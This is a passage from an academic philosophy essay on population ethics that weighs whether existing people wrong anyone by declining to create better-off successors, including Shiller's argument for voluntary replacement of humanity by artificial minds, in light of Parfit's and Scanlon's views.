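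The charge is less damaging than it looks. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel tries to show how existing with a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing, without existing with a happy life being better. He starts from a similar asymmetry about the badness of early death and explains both asymmetries by appealing to goods whose value is conditional. The charge doesn't apply to Frick, who grants that creating a happy person can be good for her and denies only that this gives us a reason to create her. Parfit's argument therefore shows that the successors' lives could benefit them, but not that the ten have a reason to provide that benefit.

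If there are existential benefits, a reason that seems impersonal can be about what is good for people. According to Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have, even if the people in the two outcomes are different. On this principle, END is in one way worse than COSTLESS because COSTLESS would give a hundred successors lives that were very good for them. We can explain this without appealing to a quantity of happiness that the universe ought to contain. This partly answers Frick's complaint that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for welfare.

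Parfit defended the principle by comparing it with a narrower one, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it is worse for people. Suppose there are three possible outcomes:

- D: Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50.
- E: Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25.
- F: Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10.

Kate is the only person in both D and E, and she does better in E, so the narrower principle counts D as worse than E. Likewise, it counts E as worse than F because Ruth, the only person in both, does better in F. But the two people in D live for a total of 120 years, compared with 85 in E and 40 in F, and D is plainly the best. The narrower principle goes wrong because it leaves out everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes. Someone who judged COSTLY only by the ten people's fall from 80 to 60 would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

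The Wide Principle ranks outcomes, however, and the No Complainants Claim is about wrong acts. Parfit said he would return to the claim but died before he could finish the paper. He replied only in part, arguing that if we fail to create happy people, nobody has a reason to regret it, but if we create them, they have a reason to be grateful. We can avoid giving people grounds for complaint by doing nothing, whereas we can give them grounds for gratitude only by doing something good for them. Parfit thought it more important to avoid complaints, but again only as a matter of degree.

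Gratitude doesn't establish a duty. People are often most grateful for things that nobody owed them, such as a stranger's large gift. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer considers the suggestion that person-affecting views rely on an asymmetry between complaint and gratitude. The ten could openly endorse that asymmetry, agreeing that the successors would have been grateful but denying that this gave them any claim.

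### Weaker reasons and claims to exist

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, accepts that there is a reason to create happy people, but only a weak one. He is replying to Christopher Belshaw, who thinks the evils in a life always count against creating it, while the goods count for nothing unless somebody desires them. Belshaw concludes that it is wrong to create people even when their lives would be worth living, because nothing offsets the suffering that every life contains. This would be a problem for anyone defending ORDINARY, since it counts against creating human descendants as well as successors. Frick's view doesn't have this result, because his requirement applies to a life as a whole.

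McMahan proposes a more moderate asymmetry. He calls a benefit or harm comparative if it makes someone better or worse off than she would otherwise have been, and noncomparative if it consists in creating her with a good or bad life. For benefits and harms of equal size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

1. not to inflict a comparative harm
2. not to inflict a noncomparative harm
3. to confer a comparative benefit
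4. to confer a noncomparative benefit

The reason to create the successors ranks last. In COSTLY, the ten would be weighing their own comparative losses against noncomparative benefits to others. But the ranking holds only for equal amounts, and here the losses are 200 and the benefits 20,000. McMahan does not say how much weaker the last reason is.

McMahan acknowledges that his view has difficulties. Most people seem to deny that there is any reason to create a person just because she would be well off. Most also think that choosing to create a better-off person matters more when the alternative is a less well-off person than when it is nobody. McMahan's view implies the reverse. If the ten reject ten successors at 200 in favor of ten descendants at 80, they forgo 120 units of benefit per person. If they reject the successors and create nobody, they forgo 200. So McMahan's view counts more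 heavily against END than against ORDINARY, which is the opposite of what Frick's view suggests.

McMahan's view may also lead to what Gustaf Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose harms count twice as much as benefits. A life with 60 units of good and 40 of bad is worth living, but under this weighting it scores −20. Creating six people with such lives would score −120, which is worse than the −100 for creating one person whose life contained 50 units of bad and no good. McMahan thinks there are ways to resist this conclusion, and he still considers his view the most plausible one available.

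Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, go further and argue that possible people can have claims on us to bring them into existence. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, one of their opponents, uses Scanlon's theory to argue that we cannot wrong people by never creating them, because nobody bears the burden of not existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that avoiding burdens is at most half of what is in our interests, and that receiving benefits is the other half. When the ten refuse, they ignore the interests of the people who would otherwise have existed and been glad of it. The successors' interest is in the kind of life they would have, just as a miserable person's would be, so nobody needs an interest in existence itself.

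This reply shows that the successors' good could matter to the ten, but it is less convincing as an account of how refusing wrongs the successors. Beard and Kaczmarek go from saying that refusing fails to do what would be good for the successors to saying that it is bad for them and a kind of harm. Parfit distinguished "less good for people" from "worse for people" to avoid that step. Also, if the ten refuse, the people whose interests they supposedly ignore never exist.

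Finneron-Burns also objects that if possible people had claims to exist, almost everything we do would wrong someone, because nearly everything we do affects who will exist. Even spending an evening reading would wrong everyone the reader could have helped to bring into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this depends on how much weight such claims have. They argue that we can give priority to existing people's claims, and that it would be ad hoc to exclude possible people merely because their claims are hard to add up.

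The discount would have to be steep for the ten to be permitted to refuse in COSTLY. If we compare claims one person at a time, each unit of a successor's gain of 200 must count for less than a tenth as much as each unit of an existing person's loss of 20. If we add the claims together, it must count for less than a hundredth as much. In COSTLESS, nobody loses anything, so even a discounted claim would make refusing wrong unless something other than welfare counted against that claim.

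A discount also leaves part of the overload problem unsolved. The number of people who might have existed is unlimited, so whatever the ten do, they will leave almost all of them out. Even if they create a hundred successors, they could have created a different hundred instead. If everyone left out has a complaint, every option faces endless complaints, and these give no particular reason against refusing. We could instead compare how much good each option does for the people it creates, but that is the Wide Principle, which doesn't depend on complaints. So it seems better to base the case for creating successors on the good it would do than on a claim that successors have on us.

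So the ten are probably right that refusing wrongs no successor. But they need the No Complainants Claim to conclude that refusing is not wrong, and Parfit's case of the woman who could wait two months before conceiving is evidence against that claim. If she doesn't wait, the child she has will have no obvious complaint, but most people think she ought to wait.

### What people say when asked

Frick doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against people who reject the asymmetry, and he thinks he hardly needs one because so many people find the asymmetry plausible. Caviola and colleagues tested lay opinion in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans recruited online imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good)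 to 7 (much better).

| Person added | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Extremely happy (+100) | 5.06 |
| Exactly neutral (0) | 4.23 |
| Extremely unhappy (−100) | 3.08 |

Participants rated adding a happy person as better than neutral. Adding a happy person raised the rating above the midpoint by about as much as adding an unhappy person lowered it below the midpoint, and the difference was not statistically significant. This surprised Caviola and colleagues, because participants in an earlier experiment had given suffering more weight than happiness. When told that happiness and suffering were equally intense, 139 people said on average that about 62% of a population must be happy for it to be good overall, though the most common answer was 51%.

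The neutral person's rating complicates the result because it was slightly but reliably above the midpoint. People seem to have liked adding a person whatever her welfare. Compared with the neutral rating of 4.23 instead of the midpoint of 4, adding the happy person was rated 0.83 points higher and adding the unhappy person 1.15 points lower. Caviola and colleagues still found no significant asymmetry when they controlled for the neutral ratings. A follow-up experiment, in which different participants judged the happy and unhappy cases, again found that people think it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones.

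Caviola and colleagues also describe an experiment by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought both a happy life and a life of suffering would be morally relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought suffering was relevant and happiness was not.

It is hard to know whether participants in such studies think only about the new person. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research by Caviola's team, found it very difficult to stop people from thinking about the parents and the rest of society. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that the evidence for symmetry comes from one question in the survey. Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal. One evaluator had only weak confidence in the main result because people's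 answers might change with the alternatives on offer. The other objected to turning the average of very different moral opinions into a statement about what "people believe". Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

Also, participants in the main experiment judged how good a world would be, not whether anyone ought to create it. People may answer differently when they imagine acting. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Caviola's team asked participants what ratio of happy to unhappy people they would require before pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one.

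## If successors would cost no one anything, is there any ground left for refusing?

The ten have 80 points each whether they choose ORDINARY or COSTLESS, and anyone who comes after them exists in only one of the two futures, so neither choice gives anyone a complaint. Yet COSTLESS contains thirteen times as much welfare as ORDINARY and is much better on most rankings of outcomes.

Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it arises from three beliefs that cannot all be true. The first is in effect the Narrow Deontic Principle, that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. The second is that giving someone a flawed life is not worse for her if the life is worth having and she could not have had a better one. The third is that some acts of this kind are wrong, as they clearly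 seem to be.

### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Parfit explained the problem by comparing three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease that will be fatal at forty unless Ruth takes a painless treatment that would let the child live to eighty. Sarah has no such treatment, so any child she conceived would die at forty, after a life likely to be well worth living, and there is no existing child she could adopt. If Clare conceived now, her child would die at forty, but she could wait, like the woman in Parfit's early paper who could delay conceiving by two months, and have a different child who would live to eighty.

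Most people think that Ruth would be wrong to refuse the treatment, that Sarah may have her child, and that Clare ought to wait. Parfit compared Sarah with Clare because this rules out many explanations of what Clare does wrong. If Clare conceives now, she treats her child just as Sarah treats hers. Sarah does not harm her child or violate its rights, so Clare doesn't either. The only difference is that Clare could have had another child who would have lived twice as long, so if she acts wrongly, it must be because of what she could have done for someone who never exists.

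This is easy to miss because people can truly say that waiting would be better for "Clare's child". The phrase refers to whichever child she has, not to one particular person. Similarly, "our descendants" may be better off in COSTLESS than in ORDINARY, even though no individual descendant would be.

The problem applies to more than parents' choices. Small changes in people's lives alter when they conceive, and so which children they have. Few people now alive would exist if nobody had invented railways or cars. Parfit imagined a community that adopts a cheap energy policy and so worsens global warming. Centuries later, floods and heat waves kill many people, but those people would never have lived under the more expensive policy.

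A generation that cannot create successors is in Sarah's position when it has ordinary children. Once it can create successors, it is in Clare's position, even though nothing about its ordinary children has changed. The parallel is closest if the ten can create only ten successors, because then the same number of people live either way.

### Does it matter less if nobody is worse off?

Parfit held that it makes no moral difference that an act like Clare's is worse for no one, a position known as the No Difference View. If he is right, Clare's reason to wait is as strong as Ruth's reason to take the treatment. Most people would condemn the ten if they could raise ten particular human descendants from 80 to 200 without making anyone worse off, and left them at 80. On the No Difference View, having ten descendants at 80 is just as bad when ten successors could have lived at 200 instead.

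Parfit at first assumed that most people would accept this view, but later acknowledged that many did not. Some prefer a Two-Tier View, on which we have moral reasons to avoid such bad effects, but weaker ones than if the effects were worse for particular people. The Two-Tier View would help the ten in COSTLY, where they can weigh their own losses against that weaker reason. It helps them much less in COSTLESS, because even a weak reason can settle a choice when there is no reason against it.

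Boonin offers them more, since he keeps the Narrow Deontic Principle, under which neither ORDINARY nor END involves a wrong. In his own example, Wilma avoids the inconvenience of taking some pills by conceiving a child with a disability rather than a different, healthy child. The principle implies that she does nothing wrong, which Boonin admits is implausible. He is more troubled that it also permits a wealthy society to raise its standard of living slightly through a risky energy policy whose toxic waste is likely to kill tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. He accepts both results because he thinks every other solution to the problem is less plausible.

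Boonin also tries to explain why we resist these results. When people are badly off because of what somebody did, that act has usually made them worse off than they would have been. Boonin thinks we find it hard to keep in mind that Wilma's child is an exception, so we see a wrong that is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this theory is hard to test, and that philosophers who at least feel they have the distinction clearly in mind still condemn such choices. David Heyd also denies that these choices are wrong, but he does not call them permissible, because he thinks we cannot evaluate them at all. His view would free the ten from blame without giving them a justification.

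### A principle for costless cases

Parfit answered Boonin with the principle that people act wrongly in making things go much worse if they had an alternative that was worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw.

This principle implies that the ten act wrongly if they turn down COSTLESS. Choosing ORDINARY makes things go much worse on any ranking that follows the totals, and creating the successors would be worse for nobody. Nothing in the example suggests that creating them would violate a right. Choosing END would be wrong for the same reason. The principle even implies that a single person acts wrongly by declining to create one very happy child, if creating the child would be worse for nobody and would make things go much better. So people who accept the procreation asymmetry will want a narrower principle.

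The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrower principle from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and his colleagues. It holds that people must not let their dependents, including their children, suffer a serious loss of happiness or opportunity if they can prevent it without changing how many people will exist or substantially burdening anyone. The principle gives no verdict on END, or on replacing ten descendants with a hundred successors. It seems to cover replacing ten descendants with ten successors, if living at 80 rather than 200 counts as a serious loss. People could not then justify refusing by appealing to a difference in numbers, because the numbers would be the same.

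Parfit thought his principle more plausible than Boonin's, but he did not argue for it at length. It is appealing because someone who lets things go much worse ought to have some reason, and she seems to have none if preventing this would require no sacrifice from anyone. Boonin could reply that real cases usually involve some sacrifice, and that his comparison with keeping money an aid agency could use still holds. Parfit answered that this changes the subject from whether an act that is worse for no one can be wrong to how much morality can demand.

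The answer is fair, but it shows how narrow the principle is. In Boonin's story, taking the pills is slightly worse for Wilma, and Parfit had to assume that it wasn't before his principle could imply that she acted wrongly. Likewise, if creating the successors took a single point from one of the ten, his principle as worded would no longer imply that refusing was wrong.

A right to reproductive freedom might also exempt the ten from the principle. If some of them wanted human children and the others stopped them, creating the successors would arguably violate that right. But a right to choose protects people from interference, and they can still exercise it badly. If all ten freely chose to create the successors, they would violate nobody's reproductive rights. The right therefore counts against forcing anyone to make way for successors, but it doesn't show that refusing to create them is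 morally acceptable.

Creating the successors might violate their rights. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child could not have existed without the contract. Some philosophers say the couple still act wrongly because everyone has a right not to be born a slave. James Woodward compares the case to a ticket agent who refuses to sell a man an airline ticket because of his race. The refusal wrongs the man even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. If the ten could create successors only as slaves, creating them would have a moral flaw even at 200 points each, and Parfit's principle would not require it.

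The ten might prefer human children. Any grief at not having them is already counted in their 80 points, but people also care about things that make no difference to their own welfare. In *Reproduction, Partiality, and the Non-Identity Problem*, Lillehammer argues that partial and impartial reasons are both basic in reproduction and that neither derives from the other. A partial concern need not be for an identifiable person. Someone can want to leave as much as possible to future members of her family, whoever they turn out to be, and many parents especially value having a child of their own.

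Lillehammer also considers the principle that nobody should have to make a sacrifice without compensation, but points out that it protects parents only when the better choice would require a significant sacrifice. A defence based on sacrifice therefore fails in COSTLESS, while one based on partiality may not. Lillehammer also suggests that public policy and a couple's choice may be governed by different values, so a preference that is acceptable in one family might be harder to defend as the policy of a whole generation.

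### Shiller's argument for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should actively choose a future much like COSTLESS. One of his two starting assumptions about technology is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to love. He admits that he cannot properly defend the claim about consciousness, but he argues briefly that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, a creature with such parts would act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences.

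The second assumption is that designers will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life go well, and designers don't have to copy them.

Shiller then adds two moral principles:

- **Future Nonmaleficence Principle:** we should not improve our own well-being at a comparatively far greater cost to future generations.
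- **Future Beneficence Principle:** we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.

Both obligations apply even when the choice changes who will exist. Shiller does not try to explain why we have them, so he assumes the non-identity problem has a solution.

The remaining premise is that the land, energy and effort that support human lives could instead support artificial lives that go better. Shiller concludes with the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that once people can design creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, they should engineer humanity's extinction and devote the resources to those creatures.

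Shiller compares this with Procreative Beneficence, a principle the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Under this principle, parents should select, from the children they could have, one whose life they expect to be at least as good as any of the others'. Savulescu had medical choices about human reproduction in mind, but Shiller thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, it doesn't matter morally that the artificial child is made of silicon. He still prefers his own principle because it also counts the generations after the next one. If people could found a lasting utopia, its benefits would keep accumulating.

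Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He does not defend forcing replacement on people who oppose it, or want anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end by having fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether people who refused replacement would do anything wrong. The ten could agree with his claim and still maintain that they may refuse.

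Shiller replies to three objections. One is that imperfections give human lives their depth, since achievements need obstacles. He grants that limits can improve a life, but thinks it would be remarkable luck if humans had exactly the right ones. We don't teach children to mismanage money so that financial stability will mean more to them later. If some frustration or even mortality makes lives better, designers could build the best amount into successors' lives.

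Another objection is that we should improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller expects it to be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair, and even perfected humans would need food and space. This is largely a prediction about technology. A critic could accept the duty to create better-off successors but predict that enhanced humans will be those successors. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short blog post, objects that humans have been making themselves more artificial, and living better, since they invented language and writing. The post offers an alternative to replacement but doesn't show that it would be as good.

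The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, and that a community of them could return much of the Earth to nature. The second reply fits badly with a footnote in which he finds it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life as well, because of the suffering in nature. He also allows that a small number of humans might remain for diversity's sake, but then humanity would not go extinct, and the dispute would be about how many humans there should be.

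*Eigenism* (2026) rejects what it calls the temptation of replacement. It argues that individuals carry the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so trillions of near-identical minds would only divide the credit for what they have in common. This may be a reason to refuse a plan to fill the world with copies, but it gives less reason to refuse ten or a hundred successors who differ from one another and live very well.

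### From not harming to improving

Shiller's weakest step is from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle to the Future Beneficence Principle. Many people who think it wrong to ruin the future for their own gain would deny that they must make it better than it would otherwise be.

They might say that polluters do something to later people, whereas people who decline to build better successors merely allow a less good future. Shiller calls the distinction between doing and allowing highly suspect. He thinks its appeal probably comes from the distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it, which gives no reason to treat his two principles differently. But this dismisses too quickly an idea on which much of ordinary morality depends. Most people think it is worse to run over a stranger through carelessness than to fail to rescue one, though nobody intends the death in either case.

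His stronger argument is that if our choices determine who will exist, we can hardly raise or lower the welfare of particular people in the far future. We can only choose between different groups with different levels of welfare. A duty not to lower future welfare must then be a duty not to choose the lower level when a higher one is available, which is already a duty to choose the higher.

Compared with COSTLY, ORDINARY leaves each of the ten better off by 20 points and contains 19,200 fewer points for those who come later. Choosing ORDINARY looks like enriching ourselves at the future's expense if we start from COSTLY, but like declining to make a sacrifice if we start from ORDINARY. A critic who wants to keep one principle and reject the other therefore needs a reason to start from ORDINARY.

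One reason is that ORDINARY is what would happen if people went on having children as they always have. Shiller replies in a footnote that when the future depends so closely on our choices, there may be no baseline independent of them. That seems right about the remote effects of an economic policy, but less so here, because the ten would have to begin an unprecedented project to reach COSTLESS but could reach ORDINARY without doing anything new. Still, the fact that a practice is usual is a poor excuse for continuing it if it does harm, as burning coal does.

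The energy case also differs from ORDINARY because burning coal causes later people to drown or die of heat, while the descendants in ORDINARY suffer nothing like that. If we accept the Future Nonmaleficence Principle mainly because we picture such victims, the principle gives little support to a duty to create people who would be better off than we are.

Parfit would point to Clare, who seems to act wrongly without having a victim. But her case involves a fatal disease. Suppose instead that she could conceive a child now who would live to eighty, or wait and have a different child who would live to a hundred and sixty. It is much less obvious that she must wait, although the difference between the two lifespans is twice as large as in the original case. Someone who judges the two cases differently can accept a duty to avoid serious misfortune without accepting a duty to surpass a normal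 human life.

Shiller's last argument is that benefits must have some moral weight. Most policies have both good and bad effects on the far future, and if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly adopt any policy. But a benefit can justify the harm that comes with it without obliging anyone to produce that benefit. For example, the pleasure of a fireworks display may justify the noise, even though nobody is obliged to hold one.

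The phrase "comparatively low cost" is also too broad if taken literally. In COSTLY, the ten lose a hundredth of what the successors receive. If the utopia lasted indefinitely, as Shiller hopes, almost any sacrifice would be small by comparison. He plainly doesn't intend that, since he says human extinction would have to be possible in relative comfort. That limit makes the Future Beneficence Principle easier to accept, but the principle then applies mainly to futures close to COSTLESS.

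### Where would the duty stop?

In *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, Sparrow (2011) makes a related criticism of Savulescu and of John Harris, another defender of enhancement. He argues that a duty to have the best children, if there is one, would be far more radical than either of them admits. In a sexist society boys may have better prospects than girls, so parents who test embryos before implanting them would have to choose boys. In a racist society they would have reason to prefer the skin colour of the dominant group. Savulescu answers that we should respond to injustice by changing society. Sparrow replies that this sacrifices the child's well-being to a social goal, which is what the new defenders of selection disliked about the old eugenics.

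He also asks why parents should choose only among their own embryos. In a given environment, two genomes will rarely offer exactly the same prospects, so one embryo will nearly always be best. If a stranger's spare embryo had better prospects than any a couple could produce, they ought to implant it. Everybody might then have reason to raise a child with the same genome. Shiller's thesis goes a step further, beyond human genes. He acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a reductio, with a conclusion that gives them grounds to reject one of its assumptions.

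Sparrow's point is also a problem for Shiller's reply about diversity. If artificial creatures should have the best lives possible, designers should use only the best design, unless several are equally good. Shiller could accept a little less welfare for the sake of variety, but he doubts it is fair to create worse-off beings for that purpose.

Another worry is what "best" means. Sparrow notes that if welfare is a pleasant feeling, the duty might require people to engineer their children for contentment, and if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, people might meet the duty by giving their children modest ambitions. Successors who reached 200 points in this way might not make the world better, and if they didn't, Parfit's principle would give no reason to create them. Shiller's examples of artificial creatures that write novels and ponder metaphysics suggest that he has richer lives in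 mind, but he offers no theory of well-being.

A limited duty, requiring parents only to give their children lives that are good enough, would avoid these results. Sparrow replies that we would then have to say what is good enough. He thinks normal human capacities are one plausible standard, and finds it hard to see any others. That standard would suit the ten well, because under it Clare acts wrongly and ORDINARY is permissible. But they would have to explain why what is normal for humans should matter morally, since under the same standard Clare would do nothing wrong if humans normally died at forty.

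### Is it extinction if somebody follows us?

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species dies out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Others also count the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Parfit took the second view when he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations.

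Neither view supplies an objection to COSTLESS. The ten live out their lives at 80, so nothing bad happens, and their successors have far more welfare than human descendants would have had. Torres nevertheless counts actively replacing *Homo sapiens* with supposedly superior beings as a form of pro-extinctionism, the view that our species should go extinct, and cites Shiller as arguing for it. People more often associate pro-extinctionism with pessimists who think life is not worth living, or with environmentalists who want to spare the biosphere, but Shiller wants there to be more good lives.

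Torres introduces the label partly because two people can both say they oppose human extinction and yet want opposite things. Some writers use "humanity" to cover any successors with a moral status comparable to ours, so on their definition humanity would survive in COSTLESS. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the word means. In a 2023 Salon article, Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. END is a final extinction. COSTLESS is terminal but not final if the successors are not human, and ORDINARY is neither.

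Lavazza and Vilaça would create artificial successors to preserve something of human values if the Earth became uninhabitable for us, but they deny that our imperfection justifies using successors to hasten our extinction. They therefore prefer successors to END but need not prefer them to ORDINARY. Defending both positions when successors would leave no one worse off requires saying that the loss of our own species matters even if better-off beings take its place, or that people may give its survival special weight. Shiller finds such an attachment to our species understandable, but he compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

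## Could existing people reasonably reject a duty to create successors?

Under Parfit's principle for costless cases, people should consider how well things would go. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts instead from what people can justify to one another. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply this test to the ten, we compare principles. One would require people to create successors whenever those successors would make the world better, and another would leave people free to refuse. A person can object to a principle because of how living under it would affect her, and her objection succeeds if it is strong enough compared with other people's objections to the alternatives.

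In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit named two limits that Scanlon places on these objections. Under the Individualist Restriction, someone who objects to a principle may appeal only to what it would mean for herself and for other individuals, considered one at a time. Scanlon imagined that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and that we can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. The viewers' combined pleasure might outweigh Jones's pain. But no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so Scanlon thought we should help Jones however many people are watching.

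Under the Impersonalist Restriction, nobody may object to a principle on the ground that it would lead to an impersonally worse outcome. Scanlon accepts that some outcomes are worse than others and that we can have strong reasons to prevent them, but he thinks these reasons belong to a different part of morality. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, recalls Scanlon's example of someone who wants to destroy the Grand Canyon to build a theme park. I can object that I could no longer enjoy the canyon, but its value in itself does not make the project unjustifiable to me.

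### Ten objections and no reply

In COSTLY, each of the ten can object that a duty to create successors would take 20 points from her. That objection is defeated only if someone has a stronger objection to the principle that lets the ten refuse. If they refuse, there are no successors to object. There may be human descendants if the ten choose ORDINARY, but these descendants would owe their lives to the refusal and would have gained nothing from the duty. Since no one has a stronger objection, the ten may refuse.

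The ten existing people can reasonably reject the duty only because successors who are never created cannot object. The ban on adding up different people's objections makes no difference here, even with a hundred possible successors. If successors could object to never existing, each would be missing a life worth 200 points, while none of the ten stands to lose more than 20, so any one successor's objection would outweigh any one of theirs.

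In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper he presented in 2025, Scanlon says that an act is wrong only if, for any principle that would permit it, someone has sufficient personal reason to reject that principle. In COSTLESS, nobody has such a reason to reject a principle permitting the ten to refuse, or one permitting them to create the successors, so they may do either. If an act were instead wrong whenever no one could reasonably reject a principle forbidding it, refusing would seem wrong, because nobody would lose any welfare under a duty to create the successors. But nobody would lose any welfare under a ban on creating them either, so by the same reasoning creating them would be wrong too, and the ten could do nothing right.

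The ten might add that they would rather decide for themselves whom to bring into existence, even if a duty would not reduce their welfare. Scanlon allows some personal objections unrelated to well-being. This one may be slight, but it is enough when there is no opposing objection.

### Extinction without victims

Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, used Scanlon's theory to assess a choice like END. She considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

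1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. Existing people might die or be in pain.
4. They might also suffer psychologically.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons. People who are never born cannot object, and the loss of civilisation is impersonal unless it affects someone. Existing people might be distressed that nobody will build on what they achieved, but that distress belongs under the fourth reason. So a generation that had no children and died out without pain or regret would do nothing wrong. The ten have 80 points each in END, so their choice seems to meet this condition.

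This also rules out any duty to procreate that we would owe to the children themselves. Beard and Kaczmarek reject that step because they think merely possible people can have claims on us. But Martin cites Finneron-Burns's 2024 book and agrees that when we ask what future people could object to, we should not count an interest in existing, so they could not object to a principle on the grounds that it would have prevented them from being born.

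None of this means that extinction doesn't matter. *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the book, suggested that the end of humanity might be bad without being unjust, since there would be no one to whom it was unjust. People could still have moral reasons to avoid it, but not reasons of justice.

### Should the badness of an outcome count?

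Parfit thought that the Impersonalist Restriction, which allows only personal reasons to count, led Scanlon to the wrong answer about future people. In a version of his energy example, a selfish policy is somewhat better for present people but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The people who live with its effects cannot object, since their lives are worth living and they would not have existed without the policy. The people who would have had better lives never exist, so they cannot object either. Under the restriction, the selfish policy therefore seems permissible.

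Scanlon says that future people have moral claims on us, so he should find this result unwelcome. To avoid it, Parfit proposed letting the people who do exist appeal to impartial reasons. Any of them could then reject a principle that permitted the selfish policy, because such policies would make things go much worse.

Scanlon excludes these reasons because he intends his test to cover only one part of morality, which he calls "what we owe to each other". Grounds for rejecting a principle must correspond to a kind of concern that we owe to other individuals, and impersonal reasons by definition do not. He adds that people can be at fault in other ways. He once called it a moral fault to ignore the pain of animals, and he still thinks it can be morally objectionable to ignore the reasons that what happens to animals gives us. He admits that he has no account of this wider part of morality.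 He could similarly say that the ten would owe the successors nothing but might be at fault for caring so little about so much good.

Parfit replied that a definition cannot settle the matter. If "wrong" just meant "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", Scanlon's test would be trivial, and people could accept it whatever their moral beliefs. The test becomes interesting when Scanlon claims that failing it makes an act blameworthy, or gives the agent reason for remorse and other people reason for indignation. Whether the ten would deserve blame for leaving the world much worse than it could have been is a substantive question. Parfit thought Scanlon could keep the restriction, but might then have to accept that preventing a much worse outcome sometimes justifies an act that fails his test.

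If we drop the restriction, it is wrong for the ten to refuse in COSTLESS. A principle that permits refusal is open to the strong objection that it lets things go much worse, while the ten can object to the duty at most because they wish to be free of it.

In COSTLY the result is unclear. Each of the ten can still cite her loss of 20 points, but they must now weigh these losses against an outcome that contains 19,000 more points than ORDINARY. Parfit expected that dropping the restriction would make little difference to most of Scanlon's reasoning. Someone could still refuse to bear a great burden to give many other people small benefits, even if bearing it would make the outcome better. But the benefits in COSTLY are not small, since each successor would receive ten times as much as any of the ten would lose.

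The ten might have a stronger case under another of Parfit's suggestions, the Contractualist Priority View. It holds that people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. In COSTLY the ten are the worst-off people in the world, with 60 points each, while the successors have 200. However, Parfit had in mind people who would be badly off if we did not help them. A successor who is never created is neither badly off nor well off, so it is hard to say how much priority the ten should have over her.

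Martin thinks that Scanlon cannot give up the Impersonalist Restriction, as Parfit's revision requires, without also giving up the ideal that people should be able to justify what they do to each person. This problem is clearest in END. If the ten choose END, they are the only living people. Suppose they all want to refuse. On Parfit's version, refusing is still wrong, because each of them could reject it on impartial grounds. But none of them is asking the others for a justification, and the good they are giving up would have gone to someone else. The idea of reasonable rejection then adds little to the claim that they had a strong reason to create the successors and no good reason not to.

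### What Scanlon has changed

In his 2025 paper Scanlon still accepts only personal reasons, but he changes how we should compare them. He used to compare one person's objection with the strongest single objection on the other side. This made it hard to explain why we should rescue five strangers from one rock rather than a single stranger from another, since each of the six has an equally strong reason to want to be saved. In a more extreme medical case from Parfit, Jack and a million other people will die at thirty. We can give Jack forty more years, or give Jack and all the others five more years each. If we compare only one person's objection with another's, we should give Jack the forty years, a conclusion Parfit thought clearly false.

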